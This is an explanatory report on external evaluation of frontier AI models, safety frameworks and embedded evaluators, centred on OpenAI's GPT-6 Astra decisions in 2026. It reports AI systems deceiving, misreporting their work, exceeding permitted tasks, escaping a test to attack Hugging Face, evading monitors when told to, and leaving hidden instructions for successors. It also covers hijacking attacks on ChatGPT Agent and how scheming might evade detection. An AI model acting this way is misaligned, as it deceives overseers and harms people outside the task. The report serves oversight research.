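In 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would give the US institute early access to its next frontier model, as The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reports. The institute, later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), first evaluated models' capabilities and then began looking for security flaws in finished products.

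One of these products was ChatGPT Agent, which can browse websites and carry out tasks for a user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), early access helped CAISI's staff understand the system, and they continued testing it after its release in July 2025. They found two new vulnerabilities, but at first thought OpenAI's other protections would stop attackers from exploiting them. They then combined the vulnerabilities with a method of hijacking the agent and got past those protections about half the time. A skilled attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites they had logged in to. CAISI told OpenAI immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

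Testers who had only a week might well have stopped when the flaws looked harmless. But CAISI developed the attack on a product already in use, so its users were exposed until the flaws were fixed.

The British institute started earlier and didn't tie its work to a particular launch. From May 2025 it tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including those for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, continuing through both releases. OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models without some of their guardrails, and access to the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. The two teams met about once a week. The institute looked for weaknesses, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and the institute tested them again.

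The testing produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI changed product settings that had let harmful content through without triggering moderation, corrected some of its enforcement and retrained parts of its filters. The institute concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, finding an attack that worked on everything required sophisticated methods and set off so many alerts that OpenAI would probably have banned real attackers before they found one.

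The details come from OpenAI, though the AI Security Institute publicly welcomed its account and directed readers to it. OpenAI doesn't report delaying either launch to fix a problem. Still, this is good evidence that outside testers can change a system while its developer is building it. It also suggests a way to work within the launch deadline, since testers who have worked on the safeguards for two months don't have to start from nothing when the final model arrives.

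### Why testing gets squeezed

Final testing follows every other stage of development, so delays in those stages leave less time for it. If a company has chosen a release date in May and finishes the model a week beforehand, the testers have a week. OpenAI's team tried to compensate by having people ready when GPT-4o arrived, but they couldn't examine the model before it existed.

Competition makes a release date harder to move. The Financial Times's sources said OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. A company that waits alone may lose customers to one that doesn't, even if both would prefer a longer test. Outside evaluators can do little about this because the developer decides whether they get access. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which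 studies AI capabilities, said evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release, and he expected this to get worse.

Managers can also see the commercial harm from a delay more easily than the safety benefit. Suppose a safety team asks for three more weeks. The sales team can estimate the lost revenue, and everyone will notice if a competitor launches first. The benefit is a somewhat smaller chance of a harm that may never happen. The delay looks like a waste if the extra tests find nothing, and skipping them looks right if nothing goes wrong, even if the company was only lucky. Managers who judge by experience alone will gradually allow less time for testing, until a failure is serious enough to change their minds.

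There is little evidence of how much a delay costs. The direct expense seems bearable. OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars arranging human evaluators for GPT-4o, a tiny sum next to the cost of building a leading system. Charnock and colleagues add the staff time needed to supervise outsiders and the risk of a later release, but they don't quantify either.

GPT-4 is the best example of a long wait that did its developer no obvious harm, since it was still the leading model when it came out. OpenAI had a larger lead over its rivals in 2023 than it has had since, so the same wait might hurt it more now. GPT-4o may be a better precedent, because OpenAI kept the launch date and delayed only the multimedia features, which needed more work. These cases don't show that waiting is harmless, but there is also little public evidence that a few extra weeks would be ruinous.

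### Rules on testing by late 2026

A common minimum test period would reduce the disadvantage of waiting, because competitors would have to wait too. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to setting one. Under the code, "at least 20 business days is appropriate" for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. SecureBio had a fifth of that time with Astra. However, only companies that sign the code commit to it, and the word "appropriate" lets them argue that a particular model needs less time.

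Signatories should also give outside evaluators appropriate access and information. The code describes three standards that could count as appropriate ("best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes) without explaining what each involves. Charnock and colleagues propose a level of access for each:

- Black-box access: evaluators send the model questions and read its answers, with minimal information about how it works. This might be enough for a minor update.
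- Grey-box access: they can also fine-tune the model and see some of its internal calculations, and they receive substantial information. This might suit a large gain in capability.
- White-box access: they can examine and alter the model's internal states and receive comprehensive information. This might suit a step change in capability, or a case where the release decision depends on their results.

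With greater access, evaluators are more likely to find a hidden ability, but it also becomes easier to steal the model or learn how to defeat its safeguards. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers, giving evaluators temporary accounts and logging their activity. Other industries already let auditors see sensitive material under similar conditions.

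According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories' reports should document external evaluations, and signatories must keep detailed records of safety and risk management for at least ten years. These documents could let a regulator discover that a test was too short, though possibly long after the release.

The EU's AI Act also lets the European Commission evaluate models itself. A draft regulation would give its evaluators access to model weights and the systems that run the model, along with every level of access that a company's own employees have. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an organisation that campaigns on AI risk, supported the draft in April 2026, arguing that testers can't detect some systemic risks by questioning a model from outside.

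In the United States, the companies' commitments are mostly voluntary. At the end of September 2026, six of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House document promising to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. NPR reported at the time that no law required such evaluations or specified how extensive they should be, and that the EU's AI Act only recommends them. Several evaluation organisations have adopted a voluntary standard, AEF-1, which states that 20 business days are often necessary for a substantially new system. They also disclose the conditions of their evaluations, which is how the public learned about SecureBio's four-day test period.

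Most of these measures concern the weeks around a release. California's SB 53 also applies earlier, because the plans it requires cover internal deployment.

A fixed testing period before release also has a drawback, because developers often keep improving a model until shortly before launch. A company that allows 20 business days must either stop changing the model for about four weeks or let evaluators test a version that may differ from the one it releases. The British institute's arrangement with OpenAI suggests a compromise, in which evaluators work on checkpoints and safeguards for months and then check the final model for differences. After its work on o3, METR suggested that outside testers start during training, but neither the EU's 20-day guideline nor SB 53 gives them a right to do so.

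## GPT-6 Astra and the gates set by safety frameworks

Longer tests help only if a bad result can change what the company does next. Companies write safety frameworks that state in advance which results require which precautions. OpenAI slowed work on GPT-6 Astra under its framework in August 2026. Less than two months later, it shelved the model's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, without announcing that the successor had crossed any of the framework's thresholds.

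### How a framework works as a gate

A safety framework starts with capability thresholds, which describe dangerous things a model might be able to do. The company tests its models against these thresholds, and if a model reaches one, it needs stronger safeguards before the company may continue. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, in an early edition that compares three policies, lists conditions for halting development and deployment if the safeguards fall short.

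OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a High and a Critical level. If a model reaches High, OpenAI can't release it until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risk of severe harm. If a model under development reaches Critical, OpenAI can't continue developing it until safeguards meet the same standard, even if the company never plans to release it.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) restates the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also reaches this level if, given only a broad goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from start to finish. These conditions are far more specific than anything OpenAI wrote down for GPT-2, but someone still has to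 decide how many systems count as "many" and how much risk is acceptable.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, oversees the framework and recommends safeguards. It can object to a plan, but the company's top leaders can overrule it, and nobody outside the company has a vote. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, the group also reports to the board's Safety and Security Committee, and a board can overrule the executives it appoints.

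Other companies have similar arrangements. At Google DeepMind, one or more internal councils approve the response when a model reaches an alert threshold. Anthropic takes high-risk cases to its board and to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that most companies' frameworks don't make clear who makes the final decision or has a veto.

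### The August slowdown

OpenAI made its main decisions about the two models within eight weeks:

| Date in 2026 | Decision | Stated grounds |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Pause Astra work that doesn't meet stricter security rules | Critical cyber capability can't be ruled out |
| By 18 August | Two-week pause in some training, with the largest planned run on hold | The Hugging Face incident and early evidence about Astra |
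| 28 August | Restart the large run | New safety and security requirements in place |
| 1 September | Classify Astra as Critical but fit for release | Tests of its cyber abilities and safeguards |
| 3 September | Begin the release | The same, with more detail in the system card |
| 28 September | Shelve GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results on two internal evaluations |

The first decision rested on a few days of internal tests and on experts' assessments. At that point, OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical but hadn't confirmed it. Acting on a suspicion makes sense when a model could do damage during the tests meant to settle the question. The decision was also a change from April 2025, when OpenAI went ahead with an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, despite a few testers' doubts.

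The pause covered only work that did not meet the stricter rules, which required measures such as isolated test environments, limited network access and better protection of the model's weights. Astra work that already met the rules continued.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, describes a wider slowdown. The company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Many Astra workloads were still waiting to move to more secure systems, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work first. (Alignment means getting a model to behave as its developers intend and to accept human oversight.) The company wrote that the changes had brought "great cost and delays" but gave no figures.

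The framework explains only part of this. OpenAI later linked the two-week pause to the July attack on Hugging Face, which involved other models but not Astra. Without the attack, the company might have secured Astra's training more slowly or stopped less of it.

OpenAI also introduced a fairly concrete rule for pausing work. Automated monitors examine a model's internal activity, reasoning and actions during training and tests that involve tools. If they detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff from the safety, security and research teams receive an urgent alert. Unless the staff establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. The company estimated that this monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing as the work it covers.

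Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that the Astra delay may have been the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber risk. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview for similar reasons in April, but that model was already finished, whereas OpenAI's decision affected training itself.

On 28 August OpenAI restarted the large run but continued to hold back some smaller experimental ones. It had described its new requirements publicly, but it didn't publish evidence that this run met them or name the people who approved the restart. Outsiders knew about the halt and the restart only because the company told them.

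### The Critical rating and the release

OpenAI announced on 1 September that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence for both judgements.

Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen some of the answers in its training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. All 20 were in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it produced working attacks on a well-protected browser and operating system.

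This is strong evidence of capability, and outsiders can confirm part of it, because OpenAI was reporting the two new flaws to the software's maintainers. The evidence about safeguards is harder to judge. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. It still did not refuse about one in twelve, so OpenAI also relies on filters, monitoring and action against suspicious accounts.

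OpenAI tested whether Astra would misbehave without a malicious user by giving it very difficult tasks in a simulation modelled on the Hugging Face incident. The test measured whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. Sol tried to attack them in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra in none. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour.

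OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published at launch, reports that OpenAI had become less able to monitor the model through its written reasoning. When testers instructed Astra to avoid detection, the monitors sometimes missed what it did. OpenAI released it anyway, pointing out that these were mostly tests in which it had told the model to misbehave, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. The decision is defensible, but the framework has no formula for weighing better behaviour against weaker monitoring.

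Six days after launch, OpenAI revised the system card to clarify which alignment tests it had built after training. It also added that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings. Customers who read the card on the first day saw a more confident version.

Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI released the model first to a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak programme, with paying ChatGPT customers and API developers to follow within days. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* says the launch version's cyber abilities were limited to defensive work, such as checking code for security problems. A small group of testers could use the model's advanced abilities, and OpenAI planned to extend them to more defenders through a tier called Daybreak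 Blue.

OpenAI was therefore offering one model at two levels of safeguards. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected partners, while OpenAI gave the public most of Astra and withheld the part it considered most dangerous. OpenAI warned that the safeguards might interrupt ordinary customers' legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

The UK AI Security Institute ran the main outside tests of Astra's behaviour, and its results were less favourable to the model than OpenAI's. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out simulated, unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it depends on. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* gives the rates as 29.2 per cent of runs for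 Astra and 6.3 per cent for Sol, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. The institute's results don't strictly contradict OpenAI's, since the tests were different and the public version has the filters. But they make it hard to accept OpenAI's description of Astra as its "most aligned model to date" on the basis of the company's own tests. The institute reported its finding on 28 September, more than three weeks after the release had begun.

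OpenAI launched a second Critical model, GPT-6 Cyber, on 5 November. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* describes it as a model built to find and exploit security flaws, available at first to a small group of vetted customers. OpenAI's researchers had used it to find 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its maker, classified as serious, and Mozilla had begun releasing fixes. OpenAI was now giving some customers abilities it had withheld from most Astra users. This is consistent with the framework, which calls for adequate safeguards at the Critical level and doesn't ban release, but it makes the quality of OpenAI's vetting very important.

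### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October and add it to ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex, but cancelled the release on 28 September. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) explains that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, did not always accurately report what it had done, and went beyond the tasks it had permission to carry out.

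Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off. The company had made the model less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up on difficult tasks, but a more persistent model may also be more likely to continue when it should stop and ask. If that was the cause, the fault came from something customers wanted, much as the flattery in GPT-4o had.

When OpenAI revised its review process after the GPT-4o update, it said deception was one of the problems that could block a launch. The cancellation is good evidence that this promise has some effect on its launch decisions. A delay over cyberattacks would have been weaker evidence, because the framework already covered them. According to the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, presented the cancellation as a normal part of business.

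Outsiders could check almost nothing. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the original Wall Street Journal report didn't identify the two evaluations on which the model had done worse. Readers therefore can't tell how high the standard was or how far the model fell short of it. The model was never released in ChatGPT, so nobody could test it independently there.

It is also uncertain how much OpenAI lost by giving up the release. The announcement came a day before its annual developer conference, an awkward time to withdraw a product. But GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, and OpenAI kept most of what it had paid for, including the base model, which it hoped to use for further training.

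### A gate before training continues

On the day of the cancellation, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents, ideally safety cases, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases.

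*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) already held that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, which includes designing, training and fine-tuning it. OpenAI's proposal would make such an explanation a condition for continuing training. A review during training could have come before the attack on Hugging Face.

According to Stelling and colleagues, safety cases for frontier AI usually rely on one or more of these arguments:

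- Inability: the model can't do the dangerous thing.
- Control: the safeguards would prevent harm even if the model could do it.
- Alignment: the model is unlikely to try.

After 1 September, OpenAI could no longer use the inability argument for Astra's cyber capabilities. It had to rely on control and alignment, which makes the decline in monitoring and the British institute's results especially relevant. A model may also gain a dangerous capability within days during training, so an inability argument would need fresh tests at successive checkpoints.

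OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and incident investigation. thezvi wasn't sure this would be enough but thought that fully implementing it would be a large improvement.

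An incident the previous week had shown why operating practices matter. On 20 September, according to Mint, an agent in training that OpenAI had designed to work offline reached a public chatbot. (Singh, in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, gives the date as 2 September.) The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but staff took about another two and a half hours to stop the run. If the alert was of the most serious kind, that was much longer than the 30 minutes the August rule allowed.

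OpenAI then halted training, tests and tool use for its most capable models. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use on 1 October, after adding safeguards and barring internet access during frontier training. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Singh doesn't say whether any of them would have justified a longer halt, but OpenAI had decided to restart without this information.

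Since then, OpenAI has hired outside assessors whose work is partly meant to complement its safety cases. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post, reported on 1 December that OpenAI had proposed thresholds that several developers would share. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before training a model past each threshold. OpenAI wants the first check to cover how well people can monitor a model, which had become harder with Astra. The proposal doesn't yet specify the threshold for that check or what a developer must do to pass.

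Shared thresholds would reduce the competitive disadvantage of stopping. thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body in early 2027. The body could compare how strictly its members apply their rules, but its value will depend on whether it can refuse permission to a member that wants to continue.

### Anthropic's weaker promise

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to include a promise to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. A rewritten version took effect in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic would no longer pause development if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor.

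A serious argument for this exception is that if one careful company stops and its rivals don't, the most advanced models may come from companies that take fewer precautions. OpenAI argued similarly in December that a developer holding back alone can lose ground. However, with competitors so close, a company that pauses only when it has a significant lead may hardly ever have to pause.

Before the rewrite, Stelling and colleagues warned that several companies measured risk relative to their competitors. If each company treats the others' behaviour as its standard, they can all become less careful without breaking their own rules. The news site Transformer titled its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*.

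Anthropic's record since then is better than that title suggests. Two months after the rewrite it kept Mythos Preview from general release, although its framework didn't require this, and late in the year it postponed pretraining of its next model by six weeks. These decisions show that a company can be cautious without a binding promise, but also that its caution depends heavily on the people in charge. Anthropic could have made Mythos Preview generally available in April and still complied with its policy.

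### How independent reviewers scored the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues, at the non-profit SaferAI, assessed the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria. The criteria came from an approach to risk management that draws on industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers scored each criterion from 0 per cent, for no mention, to 100 per cent, for the highest possible standard. They gave firm wording such as "we will" a higher score than tentative wording such as "we may consider". Two researchers split the initial scoring, and two others checked the results for consistency.

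The overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic. All figures here are percentages:

| | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26 | 21 | 41 | 49 | 34 |
| OpenAI | 32 | 28 | 38 | 35 | 33 |
| Google DeepMind | 22 | 21 | 27 | 12 | 20 |
| Median of all 12 | 16 | 17 | 21 | 20 | 18 |
| Best practice of any company on every criterion | 47 | 39 | 54 | 75 | 54 |

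The reviewers deliberately chose a demanding standard, so a score of 34 per cent isn't equivalent to failing an examination. The last row is more informative because it shows that a company could triple the median score by copying the best thing each competitor already does. The gap is widest in governance, where the necessary practices exist but most companies haven't adopted them.

Most companies scored close to zero on looking for dangers they hadn't already listed. No company reached 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words like "severe" without defining them in measurable terms. For loss of control over a model, companies tended to describe research they hoped to do instead of safeguards they would use. Only Anthropic described in any detail an executive responsible for risk, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit.

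The scores measure only what a company has written down, and its practice may be better or worse. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card after committing to share its test results. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind, but another assessment that looked at a wider range of safety work gave Meta 5 per cent and Google DeepMind 20 per cent. SaferAI had also helped to write the framework of G42, an AI company that finished third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish their reasons for every score, so readers can check them. Anthropic's one-point lead over OpenAI is based on its May 2025 policy and does not apply to the rewritten version.

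The wording of frameworks is also becoming a legal matter, because under California's SB 53 a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. The fines give companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to make them vague. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company intends to comply with the California law and the EU's AI Act. It covers released models, but it covers internal models only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight.

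### Effects that no threshold covers

Nine of the 12 companies monitor two to four kinds of danger, usually cyberattacks, biological and other weapons of mass destruction, and loss of control over a model. Only Google DeepMind covered all of these as well as harmful manipulation. Most did not explain why they had chosen some dangers and left out others.

OpenAI and Meta publish criteria for choosing which dangers their frameworks cover. A danger must be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. These conditions are sensible for a list of catastrophes, but they exclude most social effects almost by definition. For example, the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users would easily have passed such a gate.

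OpenAI does test for some social harms separately. Astra's system card reports results on emotional reliance, eating disorders and self-harm for users under 18, and Astra did better than Sol on all six subjects in that group of tests. But the framework has no High or Critical level for emotional reliance, so a poor result wouldn't automatically require any action. OpenAI would have to decide whether the result was serious enough to delay a launch.

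Ziosi and colleagues point out that the planning stage of risk management determines which effects a company emphasises and whom it consults. Companies have done that planning largely alone. The panel that reviewed the SPICE balloon trial had to consider public views and future uses as well as safety. The AI frameworks have little like these criteria. OpenAI promised in August to work with governments, safety institutes and civil society on models like Astra, but it didn't describe any public consultation on the release. Hospitals and water companies run the kind of critical systems that the Critical threshold describes. The people who depend on these services had no part in deciding who would receive Astra's most advanced tools.

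## Outside evaluators inside AI companies in 2026

Safety frameworks leave the important judgements to the company that built the model, and before 2026 outside testers usually arrived when the model was nearly finished. During 2026, several AI companies backed having independent evaluators work inside the company, with access to unfinished models, training records and staff. Anthropic and OpenAI had announced agreements by mid-November. These evaluators can see much more than earlier testers, but the published terms give them no power to delay a release.

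### Why testing the final model can be too late

Agents that had escaped from an OpenAI cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, using stolen credentials to get information they needed for a task (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that public release is "no longer the important barrier for harm" because a clever model with harmful aims can already do damage during training or internal tests (Axios, *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026).

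TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports that many safety researchers, including some at Apollo, believe the attack might not have happened if outside observers had been based permanently at OpenAI. An observer who checked the test environment beforehand might have prevented it, but one who noticed the agents only after they had escaped would have had much less chance of stopping them.

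Some faults may also become harder to find as training goes on. Apollo Research is most concerned about scheming, in which a model pursues aims its developer doesn't want while hiding its intentions or abilities. Apollo's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that a scheming model can escape detection only if it meets two conditions. It must be good enough at choosing when to misbehave that it never does anything glaring while its developer is watching, and its reasoning must be too obscure for anyone to work out what it would have done in other circumstances. Halfway through training, a model may still be clumsy and its reasoning readable. Later training could then remove the visible signs without removing the aim, and testers who see only the last checkpoint would find nothing.

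Apollo admits it is very uncertain about this. It wrote in July that nobody had yet seen a schemer emerge in ordinary development, and that a sufficiently skilled one might go unnoticed at every checkpoint. But worrying behaviour has appeared. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions during training for its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

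Testing a model also reveals little about the company using it. The damage an agent can do depends on how well staff have isolated it, who monitors it and how they respond to an alert. METR tried to cover these safeguards in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, then a public one after the companies had approved which non-public facts it could include. It plans to repeat the exercise periodically, whether or not a company is about to release a model.

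### Levels of access

OpenAI has supported outside tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4, so access to an unfinished model isn't new. Embedded evaluators may also get the company's records and the chance to question its staff. Each kind of access answers a different question:

| What evaluators can use | What they can learn | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The finished model, by asking it questions | How it behaves in their tests | It may behave differently if it recognises a test |
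| The model's internal calculations | Whether something is happening that its answers don't show | The model becomes easier to steal |
| Checkpoints | When a tendency appeared or disappeared | Large amounts of written reasoning could help a rival copy the model |
| Training data and records | Whether training rewarded the behaviour | They expose the company's methods |
| Records of the developer's decisions | How staff responded to warning signs | Nobody knows how much correction is too much |
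| Staff, internal documents and messages | What the formal records leave out | Employees may be reluctant to speak |

An evaluator can test checkpoints by sending the company a fixed set of tests to run, or by querying the checkpoints directly and adapting the tests to what it finds. Apollo prefers direct access because an odd answer often needs a follow-up question.

Evaluators can use training records to check whether they are interpreting a test result correctly. John Steidley of Palisade Research gives the example of a model that does well on a test of whether it will let people shut it down. Without the training data, an evaluator can't tell whether the model generally accepts being shut down or was trained to pass that particular test. The records can also help evaluators judge how serious a bad result is. For example, a model might pretend to go along with its training to protect its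 existing aims. This is a possible problem if it happens only in an artificial test, but if the model also did it during real training and was rewarded each time, its developer has been teaching it to deceive.

A record of the developer's decisions can reveal a problem that might not be visible even in complete training data. When developers see something undesirable during training, they often fix the task that caused it or add examples of better behaviour. Each correction can be sensible, but if staff add examples of nicer-looking reasoning whenever they see something sinister, they may eventually produce a model whose reasoning looks innocent whatever the model does. Apollo thinks developers have an incentive to play down how often they have done this, so it wants outsiders to see a log of the corrections and the reasons for them.

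Companies have good reasons to protect some of this information. Apollo distinguishes secrets that are valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from secrets that fit in a few sentences, such as an improvement to an algorithm. A company can protect bulk data by limiting how much anyone can copy out, but it has to rely on confidentiality agreements for short secrets, because an evaluator can remember them. Apollo suggests starting small, with an old training run or only the data used between two checkpoints that behave very differently. The company could also run the evaluator's searches itself and return the scores, although the evaluator would almost certainly need some raw data to improve the searches.

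### Two reviews at OpenAI in the summer

OpenAI tried an embedded evaluation from 21 July to 11 August 2026. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. The researchers worked on company devices that never left the premises, and OpenAI staff accompanied them on site.

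The researchers found several new weaknesses and described them in a 61-page report for OpenAI. The company says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected the safeguards it uses, but METR and Redwood haven't verified the fixes. The review covered the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding the system during the review.

The public did not get a broad summary until 22 October. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from it, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose the redacted material, so readers couldn't tell how much was missing. OpenAI may also have known about the weaknesses well before the summary appeared, perhaps before resuming frontier training on 1 October. METR and Redwood said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

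The same two organisations investigated the attack on Hugging Face and published their report in late August. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, they had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, spread over three visits. They noticed gaps in the records of the agents' actions, and OpenAI supplied a more complete set only on the last visit, so a two-day investigation would have relied on incomplete evidence.

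OpenAI redacted non-public information from this report too, and the investigators changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the company's comments. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed, and they praised the access they eventually received. They also acknowledged that some of their drafting, editing and redaction choices reflected a worry that developers might stop inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. A company can therefore influence a report without asking for a false statement, because the evaluators want to be invited back.

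### The September pledges

On 12 September, Amodei pledged that Anthropic would let independent evaluators work inside the company with the kind of access its employees have. Altman made the same promise for OpenAI that day. Amodei also wanted evaluators to be free to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said a few days later that they should have "editorial independence".

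The evaluators responded on 18 September with an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It had more than 100 signatories at first and over 200 by October, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. The signatories welcome the companies' support but list five conditions that an embedded evaluation must meet to be credible.

In private negotiations, Anthropic and OpenAI offered evaluators less than they had pledged. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. Three days later, Anthropic seemed to have softened its position towards some evaluators. It said the reported demands didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It also said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and what they published,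 but it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

### OpenAI's November agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations:

| | Question | Access or material | Does OpenAI pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
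| Apollo Research | Could models secretly work against their developers, and would OpenAI notice? | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and records, and approved staff | Yes |
| Goodfire | What can a model's internal workings reveal about problems in training? | Model internals during training | Yes |
| METR | What misbehaviour have OpenAI's tests and monitors missed? | Checkpoints and records from its largest reinforcement learning run | No |
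| Transluce | Are OpenAI's own alignment tests after training good enough? | Those tests and how OpenAI uses them | No |

The payment details come from Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026), which adds that METR and Transluce might accept free computing power or use of OpenAI's models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying the work supports its commitments under the White House accord signed in September.

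Apollo has published the most detailed terms. A team of six will work at OpenAI for four months and examine four claims:

- Training didn't reward the model for subverting its developer's controls.
- Strong tests and red teaming don't provoke subversion.
- Models haven't attempted it during internal use.
- OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) links to a later post that presents four claims about scheming as necessary to any safety case, so a finding against one of them could weaken OpenAI's argument for continuing to train a model. Apollo will publish one report on the first claim and another on the other three, and each will include the questions Apollo couldn't answer.

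OpenAI can withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to withhold it just because it is unflattering. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest names. The evaluators must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive with anyone else who approaches them.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's rules for publication. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, and Apollo can explain how the removal affects readers' ability to judge those conclusions. The rule for interviews is stricter. Apollo can publish a claim from an interview, such as an engineer saying that a team ignored a warning during training, only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way.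 If OpenAI refuses to confirm the claim, Apollo may report the refusal and say how it limits the conclusions.

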